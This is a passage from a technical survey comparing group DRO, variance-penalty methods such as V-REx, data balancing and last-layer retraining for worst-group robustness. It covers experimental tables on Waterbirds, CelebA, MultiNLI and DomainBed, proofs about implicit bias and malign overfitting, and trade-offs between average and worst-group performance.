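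Then they tried two kinds of regularization, which limits how closely a model fits its training data. An *ℓ2 penalty* adds a multiple of the sum of the squared parameters to the loss. They raised this multiple from the usual 0.0001 to 1.0 on Waterbirds and 0.1 on CelebA. *Early stopping* ends training before the model fits its training data perfectly, here after one pass through the data for the image networks and three for BERT. The table gives worst-group accuracy in per cent.

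| Dataset and regularization | ERM, training | ERM, test | Group DRO, training | Group DRO, test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds, standard | 100.0 | 60.0 | 100.0 | 76.9 |
| CelebA, standard | 99.9 | 41.1 | 100.0 | 41.1 |
| MultiNLI, standard | 99.9 | 65.7 | 99.0 | 66.4 |
| Waterbirds, strong ℓ2 | 35.7 | 21.3 | 97.5 | 84.6 |
| CelebA, strong ℓ2 | 40.4 | 37.8 | 93.4 | 86.7 |
| Waterbirds, early stopping | 7.1 | 6.7 | 74.2 | 86.0 |
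| CelebA, early stopping | 14.2 | 25.0 | 85.1 | 88.3 |
| MultiNLI, early stopping | 78.6 | 66.0 | 83.3 | 77.7 |

On CelebA, group DRO had the same worst-group accuracy as ERM with standard settings, but was 48.9 percentage points better with a strong ℓ2 penalty. Regularization has opposite effects on the two methods because it stops the model from fitting every training example. Under ERM, the errors fall mostly on the smallest groups, which hardly affect the average loss, so worst-group accuracy falls even on the training data. Group DRO keeps training accuracy high for those groups. Regularization also narrows the gap between training and test accuracy, so most of group DRO's advantage on the training data carries over to new pictures.

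Group DRO beat ERM on Waterbirds with standard settings, reaching 76.9% worst-group accuracy compared with 60.0%. A model can have perfect training accuracy and still have some training loss, so the group weights may still have had some influence. The choice of regularization also matters, since stronger ℓ2 penalties didn't help BERT on MultiNLI, where only early stopping worked.

### Adjusting for group size

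Even a regularized model may overfit small groups more than large ones. In the group DRO model with a strong ℓ2 penalty on Waterbirds, accuracy was 15.4 percentage points lower in testing than in training for the smallest group, but only 1.0 point lower for the largest. Sagawa and colleagues therefore add an estimate of this gap to each group's training risk $\hat R_g$:

$$\min_f\max_g\Big\{\hat R_g(f)+\frac{C}{\sqrt{n_g}}\Big\}.$$

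Here $n_g$ is the number of training examples in the group, and $C$ is a constant that the person training the model chooses. The square root comes from statistical learning theory, where bounds on overfitting often shrink in proportion to $1/\sqrt n$. With $C=2$, the adjustment is 0.267 for a group of 56 pictures and 0.034 for a group of 3,500. Group DRO then treats the two groups as equally bad when the small group's training loss is 0.233 lower. The same adjustment would not change which model ERM prefers, because it adds a constant to the average loss.

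On Waterbirds, the adjustment raised worst-group test accuracy from 84.6% to 90.5%. On CelebA, where the gaps varied less between groups, it rose from 86.7% to 87.8%. Setting $C$ too high overcorrects. At $C=4$, the small groups on Waterbirds did better at the expense of the large ones. Sagawa and colleagues found the best value, 2, using a validation set in which half of each kind of bird had the wrong background. They expect tuning to be harder and noisier when the validation data are as unbalanced as the training data.

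### Why reweighting stops mattering

Zhai, Dan and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding Why Generalized Reweighting Does Not Improve Over ERM*, explain why group DRO needs such strong regularization. They consider every method that takes gradient steps on a weighted average of the training losses, including methods that change the weights during training. Many models can fit the same training data, and a training procedure's tendency to reach a particular one is its *implicit bias*. They prove that, in certain overparameterized models, all these methods have the same implicit bias as ERM.

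The proof is simplest for linear regression with squared error and more parameters than examples:

1. The gradient of the loss on one example is a multiple of that example's input. Whatever the weights, each step therefore moves the parameters by a combination of the training inputs.
2. If the inputs are linearly independent, exactly one point that such steps can reach fits every example.
3. If the training loss goes to zero, the parameters converge to that point. The weights affect only the path.

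With a small enough learning rate, the loss does go to zero whenever the weights settle at positive values.

A small example with ten training examples and labels $y=\pm1$ shows what this means for a minority group. A core feature equals $y$. A spurious feature equals $2y$ in nine majority examples and $-2y$ in one minority example. Each example also has its own feature, which is 3 for that example and 0 for all others. A weight of 1 on the core feature and 0 on everything else would fit the data perfectly. But when all weights start at zero, training ends with a weight of 0.35 on the core feature and 0.21 on the spurious one, and the weights on the individual features correct the remaining errors.

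A new example has none of the scratches in the training examples, so its prediction depends only on the first two features. The table gives this prediction multiplied by the label, so a positive number means the prediction is correct. The ℓ2 penalty is $\mu/2$ times the sum of the squared parameters, and the loss is half the squared error.

| Training | μ | New majority example | New minority example |
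|---|---|---|---|
| Any weights that reach zero loss | 0 | 0.77 | −0.08 |
| ERM | 3 | 0.49 | −0.20 |
| Equal weight on each group | 3 | 0.30 | 0.03 |
| Group DRO | 3 | 0.38 | −0.04 |

Without the penalty, the weights make no difference, and the model gets new minority examples wrong. The penalty makes ERM worse, as it did on Waterbirds, and makes equal weighting slightly better than guessing.

Group DRO still fails here because it relies on training losses. With equal weights, the minority example has a loss of 0.076, compared with 0.178 for the majority, because its own feature makes it easy to memorize. Group DRO therefore shifts weight to the majority until the two losses are equal. With $C=0.15$, the group adjustment corrects this by adding 0.15 to the minority's loss and 0.05 to the majority's, so group DRO selects roughly the equal-weight solution.

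### How far the theorem reaches

For classification with the logistic loss (cross-entropy with two classes), the parameters of an interpolating linear model grow without limit, but their direction converges. Zhai and colleagues prove that, under similar conditions, this direction is always that of the *max-margin classifier*, which keeps the closest training example as far as possible from the decision boundary. The direction doesn't depend on the weights on the training examples either.

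The regression result extends to very wide neural networks, which behave almost like linear models during training. On any new input, the predictions of a reweighted network and an ERM network differ by at most order $w^{-1/4}$, where $w$ is the width. If a regularized network's training risk still falls below $\varepsilon$, its predictions differ from those of unregularized ERM by at most a constant times $\sqrt\varepsilon$. Getting a substantially different model therefore requires a substantially worse fit to the training data. For classification, the result for wide networks covers only regularized training.

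A linear model trained on six pictures of handwritten digits, five zeros and one 1, illustrates this. ERM, fixed weights and group DRO all converged to the same parameters, both without a penalty and with a penalty of $\mu=0.1$. The results differed only at $\mu=10$, where the training loss no longer reached zero.

The theorem assumes that training continues indefinitely, so it doesn't rule out that early stopping could help. Ordinary networks are also much narrower than the ones it covers, and their internal features change during training, so the theorem may not describe them well. Still, the CelebA results fit its predictions closely.

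*Contextures* (Zhai, 2025), a doctoral thesis on large pretrained models, uses the same analysis to propose another remedy, which is to change the loss function. The logistic loss falls exponentially as an example's score rises, so giving the example ten times the weight has the same effect as lowering its score by about 2.3, a difference that stops mattering as scores grow without limit. If the loss instead falls in proportion to 1/score, ten times the weight is equivalent to dividing the score by ten, which matters at any scale. On the six digits, the normalized parameters of group DRO and ERM ended up about 0.06 apart with the logistic loss. With a loss of the second kind, they were more than 0.22 apart and still diverging.

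### Malign overfitting

Changing the loss or the weights still leaves a model that interpolates. In *Malign Overfitting*, Wald, Yona and colleagues (2022) proved that in some settings no interpolating method can find an invariant classifier, however it chooses among the classifiers that fit the data. The title refers to "benign overfitting", the common finding that interpolating models still do well on new data from the same distribution.

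In their model, the labels $y=\pm1$ are equally likely, and the input in environment $e$ is

$$x=y\,\mu_c+y\,\theta_e\,\mu_s+\text{noise},$$

with independent normal noise of variance $\sigma^2$ in each of $d$ dimensions. The core direction $\mu_c$ and the spurious direction $\mu_s$ are perpendicular. The number $\theta_e$, between −1 and 1, controls how the spurious direction relates to the label. It is 1 in the first training environment and something else in the second. A linear classifier $w$ has an error rate of

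$$\Phi\!\left(-\frac{w\cdot\mu_c+\theta_e\,w\cdot\mu_s}{\sigma\|w\|}\right).$$

This is the same in every environment only if $w\cdot\mu_s=0$, so equalizing the risks, as V-REx tries to do, would give an invariant classifier. The *robust error* is the highest error rate over all $\theta_e$ from −1 to 1. If $w\cdot\mu_s$ is at least as large as $w\cdot\mu_c$, the classifier does no better than chance when $\theta_e=-1$, so its robust error is at least 1/2.

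The theorem says that for any training sets with more than 65 examples per environment, there are choices of $d$, $\sigma$ and the lengths of $\mu_c$ and $\mu_s$ for which three statements hold, each with a probability of at least 99%:

- Interpolation is easy. The average of $yx$ over the training examples classifies all of them correctly.
- Any method that classifies every training example correctly, with some minimum margin, has a robust error of at least 1/2.
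- A two-stage method that doesn't interpolate has a robust error below any target chosen in advance.

The minimum margin can be very small, and it serves to exclude classifiers that fit training points as isolated exceptions. The theorem also limits how strongly the second environment can reverse the spurious relation, and this limit depends on the margin and the sample sizes.

An invariant classifier that interpolates does exist, since $w=\mu_c$ fits the training data with high probability. The trouble is that the data don't contain enough information to find it. The proof is easiest to follow for $\theta_2=0$, leaving out constants and small corrections:

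1. There are far more dimensions than examples. The data say nothing about where $\mu_c$ and $\mu_s$ point outside the space spanned by the training inputs, so any part of $w$ outside that space is almost perpendicular to both. It is enough to consider classifiers of the form $w=\sum_i b_i y_i x_i$.
2. In so many dimensions, the training inputs are nearly perpendicular to each other, so the score of example $i$ comes mainly from its own coefficient $b_i$. Let $w$ have length 1. To fit the $N_1$ examples of the first environment with margin $\gamma$, their coefficients must add up to at least about $N_1\gamma$. The coefficients of the $N_2$ examples in the second environment can add up to at most about $\sqrt{N_2}$.
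3. Only the first environment's examples contain the spurious signal, while all the examples contain the core signal. This gives

$$\frac{w\cdot\mu_s}{w\cdot\mu_c}\;\gtrsim\;\frac{\|\mu_s\|^2}{\|\mu_c\|^2}\cdot\frac{N_1\gamma}{N_1\gamma+\sqrt{N_2}}.$$

If the spurious signal is strong enough compared with the core signal, the ratio exceeds 1 and the robust error is at least 1/2. For a classifier to be invariant, the first environment's coefficients must sum to zero, but fitting those examples requires a positive sum.

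The result is most severe when the second environment is small, where it holds even if the core and spurious signals are similarly strong. With equally large environments and a tiny margin, the spurious signal has to be much stronger than the core signal. So the theorem proves that interpolation makes invariance impossible in some settings, but it doesn't cover every dataset.

### A second stage on held-out data

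The successful method in the theorem splits each environment's data in half. It uses the first half to train separate classifiers, $w_1$ and $w_2$, for the two environments, and these may fit that half perfectly. It uses the second half to choose the numbers $v_1$ and $v_2$ in the combined classifier $v_1w_1+v_2w_2$. It picks the combination with the highest scores for correct labels among those whose average score on positive examples is the same in both environments.

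For example, when $\theta_1=1$ and $\theta_2=0.5$, the best combination is proportional to $2w_2-w_1$. The spurious signals cancel because $2\times0.5-1=0$, leaving the core signal. Like MM-REx, this extrapolates with a negative weight, but it applies the weight to classifiers. A combination with only two adjustable numbers can't memorize hundreds of examples, so the equality constraint measures a real difference between the environments.

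Wald and colleagues tested both objectives in simulations with 800 examples from one environment and 100 from the other. In low dimensions, group DRO, V-REx and other methods had a clearly lower robust error than ERM. As the number of dimensions grew, these methods all began to fit the training data perfectly, and their advantage over ERM shrank. The two-stage method still found robust classifiers in high dimensions, using the V-REx penalty in its second stage to fit only two parameters instead of the whole model.

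An experiment on Waterbirds tested a related fairness penalty, which reduces the difference between backgrounds in the share of positive examples that the classifier misses. The classifiers were linear and used varying numbers of random features computed from a pretrained network. The penalty reduced the difference until the classifier began to interpolate, at about 1,000 features, and had little effect beyond that. In the two-stage version, it reduced the difference by 20% on average, regardless of the number of features. Both stages used the same images, so keeping the second stage small was enough here, even without held-out data.

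Last-layer retraining, which Wald and colleagues list among similar methods, follows the same plan in a deep network. It keeps the features learned with ERM and refits only the final linear layer, usually on held-out data with balanced groups. This can help when the network has learned the core feature but gives it too little weight, though not when it never learned that feature.

### Can a variance penalty prevent memorization?

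The argument so far assumes that the model fits its training data perfectly. *Understanding Domain Generalization* (2024) reports that a strong variance penalty can prevent a perfect fit when some labels are wrong.

The paper first explains why wrong labels make shortcuts more attractive. Suppose a shortcut agrees with the true label in a share $\gamma$ of $n$ examples, and a share $\eta$ of the labels are flipped at random. A classifier that uses the core feature has to memorize the $\eta n$ flipped examples. One that uses the shortcut has to memorize more, but the difference is only

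$$n(1-\gamma)(1-2\eta).$$

With 1,000 examples and $\gamma=0.99$, a model that uses the shortcut must memorize 10 more examples if all labels are correct, and 5 more if a quarter are wrong. Gradient descent favours solutions with small parameters, and memorizing examples makes the parameters larger. Label noise therefore removes part of the shortcut's disadvantage. In simulations with these values of $n$ and $\gamma$, adding noise raised the error much more in the minority groups than in the majority groups. Collecting more data reduced the error in both.

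The paper's next experiment used small networks trained on Colored MNIST with 25% label noise. After 5,000 steps, group DRO was clearly better than ERM and slightly behind V-REx. After 20,000 steps, ERM and group DRO had memorized many of the wrong labels, while V-REx and Invariant Risk Minimization had memorized far fewer. Yet memorizing every label would have made all the training risks zero, and therefore equal.

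According to the paper, a network has to memorize each wrong label separately, which disturbs the balance between environments and so increases the penalty. This effect can be strong enough to make V-REx's gradient weight negative for an environment whose risk is more than $1/(2\beta)$ below the mean. Since risks can't be negative, this remains possible until the mean training risk falls below $1/(2\beta)$, which is 0.00005 at $\beta=10{,}000$. A very strong penalty can therefore keep V-REx away from interpolation for a long time, whereas group DRO's weights are never negative and always reward a closer fit to some group.

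This advantage did not carry over reliably to photographs. The paper fine-tuned pretrained ResNet-50 networks on Waterbirds and CelebA, with the usual four groups as environments, and selected models by worst-group validation accuracy. The table gives worst-group test accuracy in per cent.

| Method | Waterbirds, no added noise | Waterbirds, 10% noise | CelebA, no added noise | CelebA, 10% noise |
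|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 86.7 | 61.4 | 88.1 | 63.1 |
| Group DRO | 84.9 | 61.9 | 87.6 | 63.0 |
| V-REx | 87.4 | 59.2 | 89.3 | 60.2 |

V-REx did slightly better than the others without added noise and slightly worse with it, the opposite of what the theory suggests. In a second version, each dataset had only two environments, one with twice as many minority examples as the other. In this version, V-REx had the highest accuracy of the three methods with 10% noise, by 1.0 point on Waterbirds and 4.5 points on CelebA.

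Part of the explanation may be that pretrained networks need few training steps, which left little time for memorization under any of the methods. In the two-environment version, the strength of the shortcut also differed by less than 2 percentage points between environments, compared with 10 in Colored MNIST, so the variance penalty had little variation to act on. The search for good settings was also limited, and group DRO did worse here than in Sagawa and colleagues' experiments.

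### Do variance penalties need the same remedies?

Variance penalties need most of the same remedies as group DRO, because the first part of Zhai and colleagues' proof also applies to them. Each V-REx update is a gradient step on a weighted sum of the training losses, and the proof doesn't require the weights to be positive. If V-REx drives the training loss of an overparameterized linear model to zero, it reaches the same solution as ERM, whatever the value of $\beta$. RVP, which penalizes the standard deviation instead, keeps the weights unequal as the risks shrink but reaches the same solution.

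An ℓ2 penalty keeps the training risks above zero, so they can differ between groups, but a small group's training risk may still understate its risk on new examples. In the example with ten training examples and $\mu=3$, V-REx with $\beta=0$ gives the groups equal weight and gets new minority examples right. As $\beta$ rises, V-REx moves weight towards the majority, as group DRO does, and it gets new minority examples wrong once $\beta$ exceeds about 2. Sagawa and colleagues' adjustment would help here too. Adding $C/\sqrt{n_g}$ to each group's risk before calculating the variance, with $C$ about 0.15, keeps V-REx close to the equal-weight solution at any $\beta$.

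Early stopping is harder to combine with V-REx than with group DRO. A strong penalty must take effect after the network has learned useful features but before it has memorized its training data. Krueger and colleagues managed this on Colored MNIST, where V-REx's training accuracy was 71.5%. A network that read every digit correctly would score 75%, so theirs had probably memorized few of the flipped labels. If a network learns features and memorizes exceptions at about the same time, there may be no good time to introduce the penalty. Measuring the variance on held-out data, with most of the network fixed, avoids this problem.

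Pretraining helps both objectives by giving them a better starting point. Zhai and colleagues proved that the final model depends on the training examples and the starting point, so they recommend more data, data augmentation (adding altered copies of training examples) and better pretrained models. Zhai argues in the 2025 thesis that this matters for today's large models because their pretraining data are so broad that most later uses involve familiar data in new proportions. Reweighting is supposed to handle this kind of shift.

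But pretraining alone is not enough, since the networks that reached only 41.1% accuracy in the worst CelebA group had also started from pretrained weights. Sarridis and colleagues found very different worst-group results for two models with almost the same ImageNet accuracy, which suggests that the benefit depends heavily on the choice of pretrained model.

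## How much average performance does each give up?

ERM achieves the lowest average risk possible for a given type of model, so any other method can at best match it. Group DRO allows a higher average risk in order to lower the worst-group risk, while a variance penalty allows it in order to make the risks more equal.

Let $p_g$ be group $g$'s share of the data, and let $f^*$ be the predictor with the lowest average risk $\sum_g p_gR_g$. Any predictor whose group risks differ from those of $f^*$ is worse for at least one group. If it were no worse for any group, at least one of its group risks would be lower, and so would its average risk, which contradicts the choice of $f^*$.

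By the same argument, if the risk of a group with share $p$ falls by $\Delta$, the average risk across the other groups must rise by at least $p\Delta/(1-p)$. This minimum is tiny for a small group. The smallest Waterbirds group makes up 1.2% of the training pictures, so lowering its risk by 0.50 could raise the average risk of the others by as little as 0.006. The actual increase is larger if the change that helps the small group suits the others poorly.

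Group DRO gives up no average performance if one predictor is the best possible for every group and the model can represent it. That predictor minimizes both the average loss and the maximum group loss, whatever the groups' shares. This can happen with two hospitals that see different mixes of patients, if the same symptoms mean the same thing in both. The Waterbirds dataset comes close, because a perfect bird recognizer would be best in all four groups. The average performance lost there comes mostly from imperfect training on few examples. A variance penalty may still reduce average performance in such cases, because when groups differ in noise, it can raise the loss on the less noisy groups to bring it closer to the loss on the others.

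### The first gains are cheap

When the groups do conflict, the loss in average performance starts near zero and then rises as training puts more weight on the smaller group. Suppose 10% of the data follow $Y=2X$ plus noise and the other 90% follow $Y=X$ plus noise. The noise and $X$ have mean 0 and variance 1 in both groups, and the model predicts $cX$. The small group's risk is $1+(2-c)^2$ and the large group's is $1+(c-1)^2$. Training with weight $w$ on the small group gives $c=1+w$.

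CVaR and the variance penalty reach the same predictors if both count each group in proportion to its size. For CVaR, this means capping each group's weight at its share of the data divided by $\alpha$.

| Weight on small group | CVaR level α | Variance penalty β | Average risk | Small group's risk | Total gain per unit of average lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 (ERM) | 1 | 0 | 1.09 | 1.81 | – |
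| 0.2 | 0.50 | 0.9 | 1.10 | 1.64 | 17 |
| 0.3 | 0.33 | 2.8 | 1.13 | 1.49 | 8 |
| 0.4 | 0.25 | 8.3 | 1.18 | 1.36 | 5 |
| 0.5 (group DRO) | 0.20 or less | infinite | 1.25 | 1.25 | 3.5 |

ERM minimizes average risk, so a small step away from its solution barely raises the average. The last step in the table lowers the small group's risk by 0.11 and raises the average by 0.07. Group DRO has no setting for stopping earlier, so it gives the solution in the last row.

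*The Statistical Fairness-Accuracy Frontier* (Fallah, Jordan and Ulichney, 2025) studies linear models of this kind with two groups. A predictor is on the frontier if no other predictor lowers either group's risk, or the gap between the two risks, without raising another of these three quantities. When the noise levels are similar, varying the weight from 0 to 1 traces the whole frontier.

When noise is very unequal, the equal-risk predictor can lie beyond the point that is best for the noisier group. It did in the earlier regression example, where it was no better than ERM's predictor for the noisy group and much worse for the clean one. Someone who cares only about the two groups' risks would never choose it, but it is still on Fallah and colleagues' frontier because they count a smaller gap between the risks as an advantage in itself.

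### Prices on three datasets

Sagawa and colleagues compared ERM, equal sampling of the groups and group DRO after tuning each one. They tried several strengths of the ℓ2 penalty on the image datasets and stopped training where worst-group validation accuracy was highest. The table gives test accuracies in per cent.

| Dataset | Method | Average | Worst group | Worst-group points gained per average point lost |
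|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | ERM | 97.0 | 63.7 | – |
| | Equal sampling | 95.1 | 88.0 | 12.8 |
| | Group DRO | 93.5 | 91.4 | 7.9 |
| CelebA | ERM | 94.9 | 47.8 | – |
| | Equal sampling | 92.9 | 83.3 | 17.8 |
| | Group DRO | 92.9 | 88.9 | 20.6 |
| MultiNLI | ERM | 82.8 | 66.4 | – |
| | Equal sampling | 81.2 | 64.8 | loses on both |
| | Group DRO | 81.4 | 77.7 | 8.1 |

A point of worst-group accuracy covers far fewer people than a point of average accuracy, so these ratios can look more favorable than a count of people would. Blond men make up 0.85% of CelebA's training pictures. Suppose they are the group that ERM handles worst, and consider 10,000 test pictures with the same proportions. Group DRO gets at least 35 more of the 85 blond men right than ERM does, but 200 fewer pictures right overall, so it must get at least 235 more of the other pictures wrong. The ratio in the table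 is informative if the small group's share could grow after deployment, or if its members have a claim to a minimum standard. Otherwise, the count of pictures is a better guide.

On Waterbirds, too, average accuracy falls faster as the worst group improves. With standard regularization, group DRO raised worst-group accuracy by 16.9 points without lowering average accuracy (97.4%, compared with 97.3% for ERM). This is consistent with the proof, which concerns true risks, because a trained network only approximates the minimizer. A strong ℓ2 penalty added 7.7 points in the worst group and lowered average accuracy by 0.8 points. Adjusting for group size then added another 5.9 points in the worst group and lowered the average by 2.9. On CelebA, the adjustment had a smaller effect, adding 1.1 points in the worst group and lowering the average by 0.1.

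### Can balanced data do the same for less?

Equal sampling did well on two of the three datasets, so group DRO's moving weights may not be worth the trouble. Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues (2021) tested this in *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy*, using 50 random settings per method and dataset, each run five times. Besides equal sampling, they tried randomly discarding examples until every group was the size of the smallest one. The table gives worst-group test accuracies in per cent. Its last column shows how much the mean changed when they allowed only weak regularization.

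| Method | CelebA | Waterbirds | MultiNLI | CivilComments | Mean | Weak regularization |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 79.7 | 85.5 | 67.6 | 61.3 | 73.5 | −9.4 |
| Equal sampling | 84.3 | 87.6 | 69.6 | 72.0 | 78.4 | −12.0 |
| Discarding | 85.6 | 89.1 | 68.9 | 71.8 | 78.8 | −1.5 |
| Group DRO | 86.9 | 87.1 | 78.0 | 69.9 | 80.5 | −10.3 |

The three methods that use group labels showed a statistically significant difference only on MultiNLI. Discarding examples keeps just 3% of CelebA and 5% of Waterbirds, yet it matched group DRO on both. It also depends much less on regularization because it removes majority examples, whereas reweighting stops having an effect once a model fits all the training data.

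ERM's worst-group accuracy on CelebA was 79.7% in Idrissi and colleagues' comparison, compared with 47.8% in Sagawa and colleagues'. It was probably higher because Idrissi and colleagues also tuned the learning rate and batch size. Group DRO's advantage over ERM on CelebA was therefore 7.2 points instead of 41.1. The favorable trade-offs in the earlier table partly reflect a weak ERM baseline. Idrissi and colleagues' comparison doesn't include average accuracy, so it doesn't show how much group DRO gives up against a better-tuned ERM.

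With discarding, each pass through the data took 5 minutes, compared with 39 for group DRO. This difference overstates the time saved when the smaller dataset needs more passes. On Waterbirds, the best model trained with discarding needed about 175 passes, and the best group DRO model needed 6.

Idrissi and colleagues suggest that MultiNLI is the exception because negation words appear in only a small part of the data, so a model has to learn other features anyway. Balancing removes this mild shortcut completely but discards about 96% of the examples. Group DRO can shift the group weights by as much as the losses require.

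Balancing may also be the main reason last-layer retraining on held-out data works. In *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining*, Hill, LaBonte and colleagues (2025) found that retraining gave no improvement over ERM when the held-out data had the same group proportions as the training data, but large improvements when the groups were better balanced. Their experiments didn't support their initial suspicion that the held-out features were less distorted by training. Two methods that seemed to work without balanced groups turned out to balance them implicitly. Retraining is therefore an option that takes little compute for someone who has group labels only for a small held-out set.

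Discarding data can even help for statistical reasons. *Why does Throwing Away Data Improve Worst-Group Error?* (2022) proves that it lowers the worst-group error of a max-margin classifier in a setting with heavy-tailed data, where extreme examples are common. A large group contains more of these examples than a small one, and they can misplace the decision boundary.

But equal weights aren't always the right ones. Thudi and Maddison (2024), in *MixMax*, proved that for a sufficiently flexible model, group DRO is the same as ordinary training on one particular mixture of the groups, the one whose lowest achievable risk is highest. For cross-entropy and squared error, finding that mixture is a concave problem, with no false peaks. Their method has three steps:

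1. Train a separate model on each group.
2. Combine the models' predictions to estimate the best predictor for any mixture, and adjust the mixture's weights to raise that predictor's risk.
3. Train a new model on the resulting mixture, or use the combined predictions directly.

Suppose that for some input the label is 1 with probability 0.9 in one group and 0.6 in the other. Balanced training predicts 0.75, giving cross-entropy risks of 0.398 and 0.727. MixMax gives the true worst-case solution by predicting 0.6, the available value closest to one half, with risks of 0.551 and 0.673. Compared with balanced training, this lowers the worst risk by 0.054 but raises the average by 0.050. In experiments with decision-tree models on tabular data, MixMax improved on balancing by a relative 2.3–5.9% when the groups differed moderately in their labels.

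### What a variance penalty costs

The same ratio makes little sense for V-REx on Colored MNIST, because relying on shape instead of colour raises both the average and the worst training error. V-REx's gain is in the test environment. Sagawa and colleagues tested only on groups present in training, so their accuracies don't measure this kind of gain.

When the groups are known, a moderate penalty can lower average performance only slightly. *Maximum Weighted Loss Discrepancy* (2019) trained logistic regression on four datasets with a penalty on the variance of average losses between demographic groups, calculated separately for each label. Halving this variance raised the average loss by only 1–2%. On COMPAS, one setting lowered accuracy from 66.8% to 66.1%. It narrowed the difference in false positive rates between white and black defendants from 18 to 2 percentage points, and the difference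 in false negative rates from 30 to 10. A stronger penalty lowered accuracy by another half point and left both differences at 4. These figures measure gaps, so they don't show how much of the narrowing came from helping the worse-off group.

*Towards Out-of-Distribution Adversarial Robustness* (2022) uses as its environments different kinds of adversarial attack, which are small changes to a picture designed to fool a classifier. Risk extrapolation often lowered accuracy in the easiest environments, usually the unaltered pictures, but raised worst-case accuracy by much more. Changing the penalty weight $\beta$ shifted performance between easier and harder attacks.

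In *Fairness-informed Pareto Optimization*, Tanji, Vaiter and Laguel (2026) tested a fairness penalty and the worst-case approach on the same data. They trained logistic regression on samples of US employment records, with men and women as the groups, and drew the *Pareto front*, the pairs of group risks where neither can fall unless the other rises. As they strengthened the penalty, the models moved away from the front, so other models would have been better for both groups. Their penalty compared individuals rather than measuring the variance of group risks, but V-REx can also leave the front once one of its gradient weights becomes negative.

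Group DRO's solution is on the Pareto front if it is unique. Tanji and colleagues state that it is on the front for all convex losses, but convexity alone is not enough, because two models can tie on the worst group while one is better on another group. The ℓ2 penalty in their models rules out such ties.

They also propose BADR, a method that pursues equality without leaving the front. It trains on a weighted average of the group losses and adjusts the nonnegative weights to minimize any chosen measure of unfairness. If that measure is the variance of the group risks, BADR finds the most equal model on the front and never levels down. It therefore could not select the classifier that uses shape on the original Colored MNIST environments.

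Across 102 datasets with two gender groups, mean test accuracy was 76.37% with uniform weights, 76.33% with worst-group training and 76.28% with BADR. BADR reduced the chosen measure of individual unfairness from 0.343 to 0.295, while worst-group training reduced it only to 0.337. Such small losses in accuracy suggest that one model suits men and women about equally well on these tasks.

Results on CivilComments show that group DRO is not always the most cautious choice in practice. *Bulk-Calibrated Credal Ambiguity Sets* (2026) plots mean against worst-group accuracy for ERM, CVaR, group DRO and a worst case over non-negative weights in a chi-square ball. In one variant with simple text features, group DRO had a mean accuracy of 85.6% and a worst-group accuracy of 42.5%. The paper's own group-based method had 82.9% and 48.5%, so its worst-group accuracy was 6.0 points higher and its mean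 accuracy 2.7 points lower. None of these studies compares V-REx and group DRO over a range of strengths, which would be needed to judge fairly how much average performance each gives up.

### Choosing the strength

The CVaR level $\alpha$ is the easiest setting to interpret because it limits how much any group's share can grow. A hospital that expects a group's share to double at most can set $\alpha=0.5$ without tuning. In the example with two linear groups, $\alpha=0.5$ achieved more than a quarter of the possible improvement while giving up one sixteenth as much average performance as group DRO.

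A group weight also has a direct meaning: how much one group's errors matter relative to another's. In an example from Fallah and colleagues, one of two groups makes up 90% of the population. Giving that group a weight of 0.9 counts every person equally, while a weight of 0.5 counts both groups equally. With limited data, however, the trained model may not strike the intended balance, because estimation error can raise one group's risk and lower the other's even when it barely changes the weighted total.

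They therefore also ask where to collect more data. If the distribution of the inputs is known, it helps to sample more from the group that has more weight, noisier outcomes or inputs that matter more to the objective. If the distribution is unknown and the relation between input and outcome differs greatly across groups, the sample sizes should be closer to equal.

The penalty weight $\beta$ is harder to set. V-REx allows the mean risk to rise by up to $\beta$ times the reduction in variance. At $\beta=10$, cutting the standard deviation from 0.10 to 0.05 allows the mean to rise by up to 0.075. Few people know in advance how large a rise they would accept, and the right $\beta$ depends on the scale of the loss. Validation on known groups doesn't help choose $\beta$ if the goal is to perform well in a new environment, as the Colored MNIST results showed.

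Too strong a penalty can cause a different failure, in which the network answers with the opposite of the colour. Krueger and colleagues found this with some settings and recognized it because such a network does better in the test environment than in training, but that check requires test data. A more realistic test is to hold out one whole training environment at a time, which needs at least three environments so that two remain for calculating a variance.

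Sagawa and colleagues' group adjustment $C$ only corrects for overfitting in small groups, so it isn't a way to favor one group over another. They tried whole numbers from 0 to 5 and kept the one with the highest worst-group validation accuracy. One could also estimate $C$ directly by multiplying the difference between a group's training and validation losses by $\sqrt{n_g}$, where $n_g$ is the number of training examples in the group.

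Validation data with group labels matter for all these methods, including ERM. When Idrissi and colleagues selected models by average validation accuracy, which doesn't require group labels, mean worst-group accuracy fell by 14.9 points for group DRO, 10.4 for discarding and 15.6 for ERM. Where no group labels exist, Gourabathina and colleagues select by the accuracy of the worst class, which requires only class labels. This can reveal low accuracy on a class, but not on a group within a class that the model otherwise classifies well.

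## Which works better on real data and in large models?

On natural image datasets, neither objective reliably beats ERM. Eastwood and colleagues (2022) compared the methods on DomainBed, which trains an image network on all but one of a dataset's environments and tests it on the remaining one. They tuned the settings using only validation data from the training environments. The accuracies below are percentages averaged over every choice of test environment. EQRM is the quantile method, whose simplest version penalizes the standard deviation of the risks.

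| Dataset | Environments | ERM | Group DRO | V-REx | EQRM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VLCS | Four photo collections | 77.5 ± 0.4 | 76.7 ± 0.6 | 78.3 ± 0.2 | 77.8 ± 0.6 |
| PACS | Photos, paintings, cartoons, sketches | 85.5 ± 0.2 | 84.4 ± 0.8 | 84.9 ± 0.6 | 86.5 ± 0.2 |
| OfficeHome | Household objects in four styles | 66.5 ± 0.3 | 66.0 ± 0.7 | 66.4 ± 0.6 | 67.5 ± 0.1 |
| Terra Incognita | Wildlife cameras at four locations | 46.1 ± 1.8 | 43.2 ± 1.1 | 46.4 ± 0.6 | 47.8 ± 0.6 |
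| DomainNet | Six styles, from photos to doodles | 40.9 ± 0.1 | 33.3 ± 0.2 | 33.6 ± 2.9 | 41.0 ± 0.3 |
| Average | | 63.3 | 60.9 | 61.9 | 64.1 |

V-REx's low average comes entirely from DomainNet. Without that dataset, the averages are 68.9 for ERM, 67.6 for group DRO, 69.0 for V-REx and 69.9 for EQRM. DomainNet's styles differ greatly in difficulty, and both group DRO and V-REx shift weight towards the hardest ones, which may explain why each lost more than seven points there. But EQRM also gives harder environments more weight, and it lost nothing. CORAL had the highest average in the comparison, 64.6. It makes the statistics of a network's features similar across environments and doesn't compare risks.

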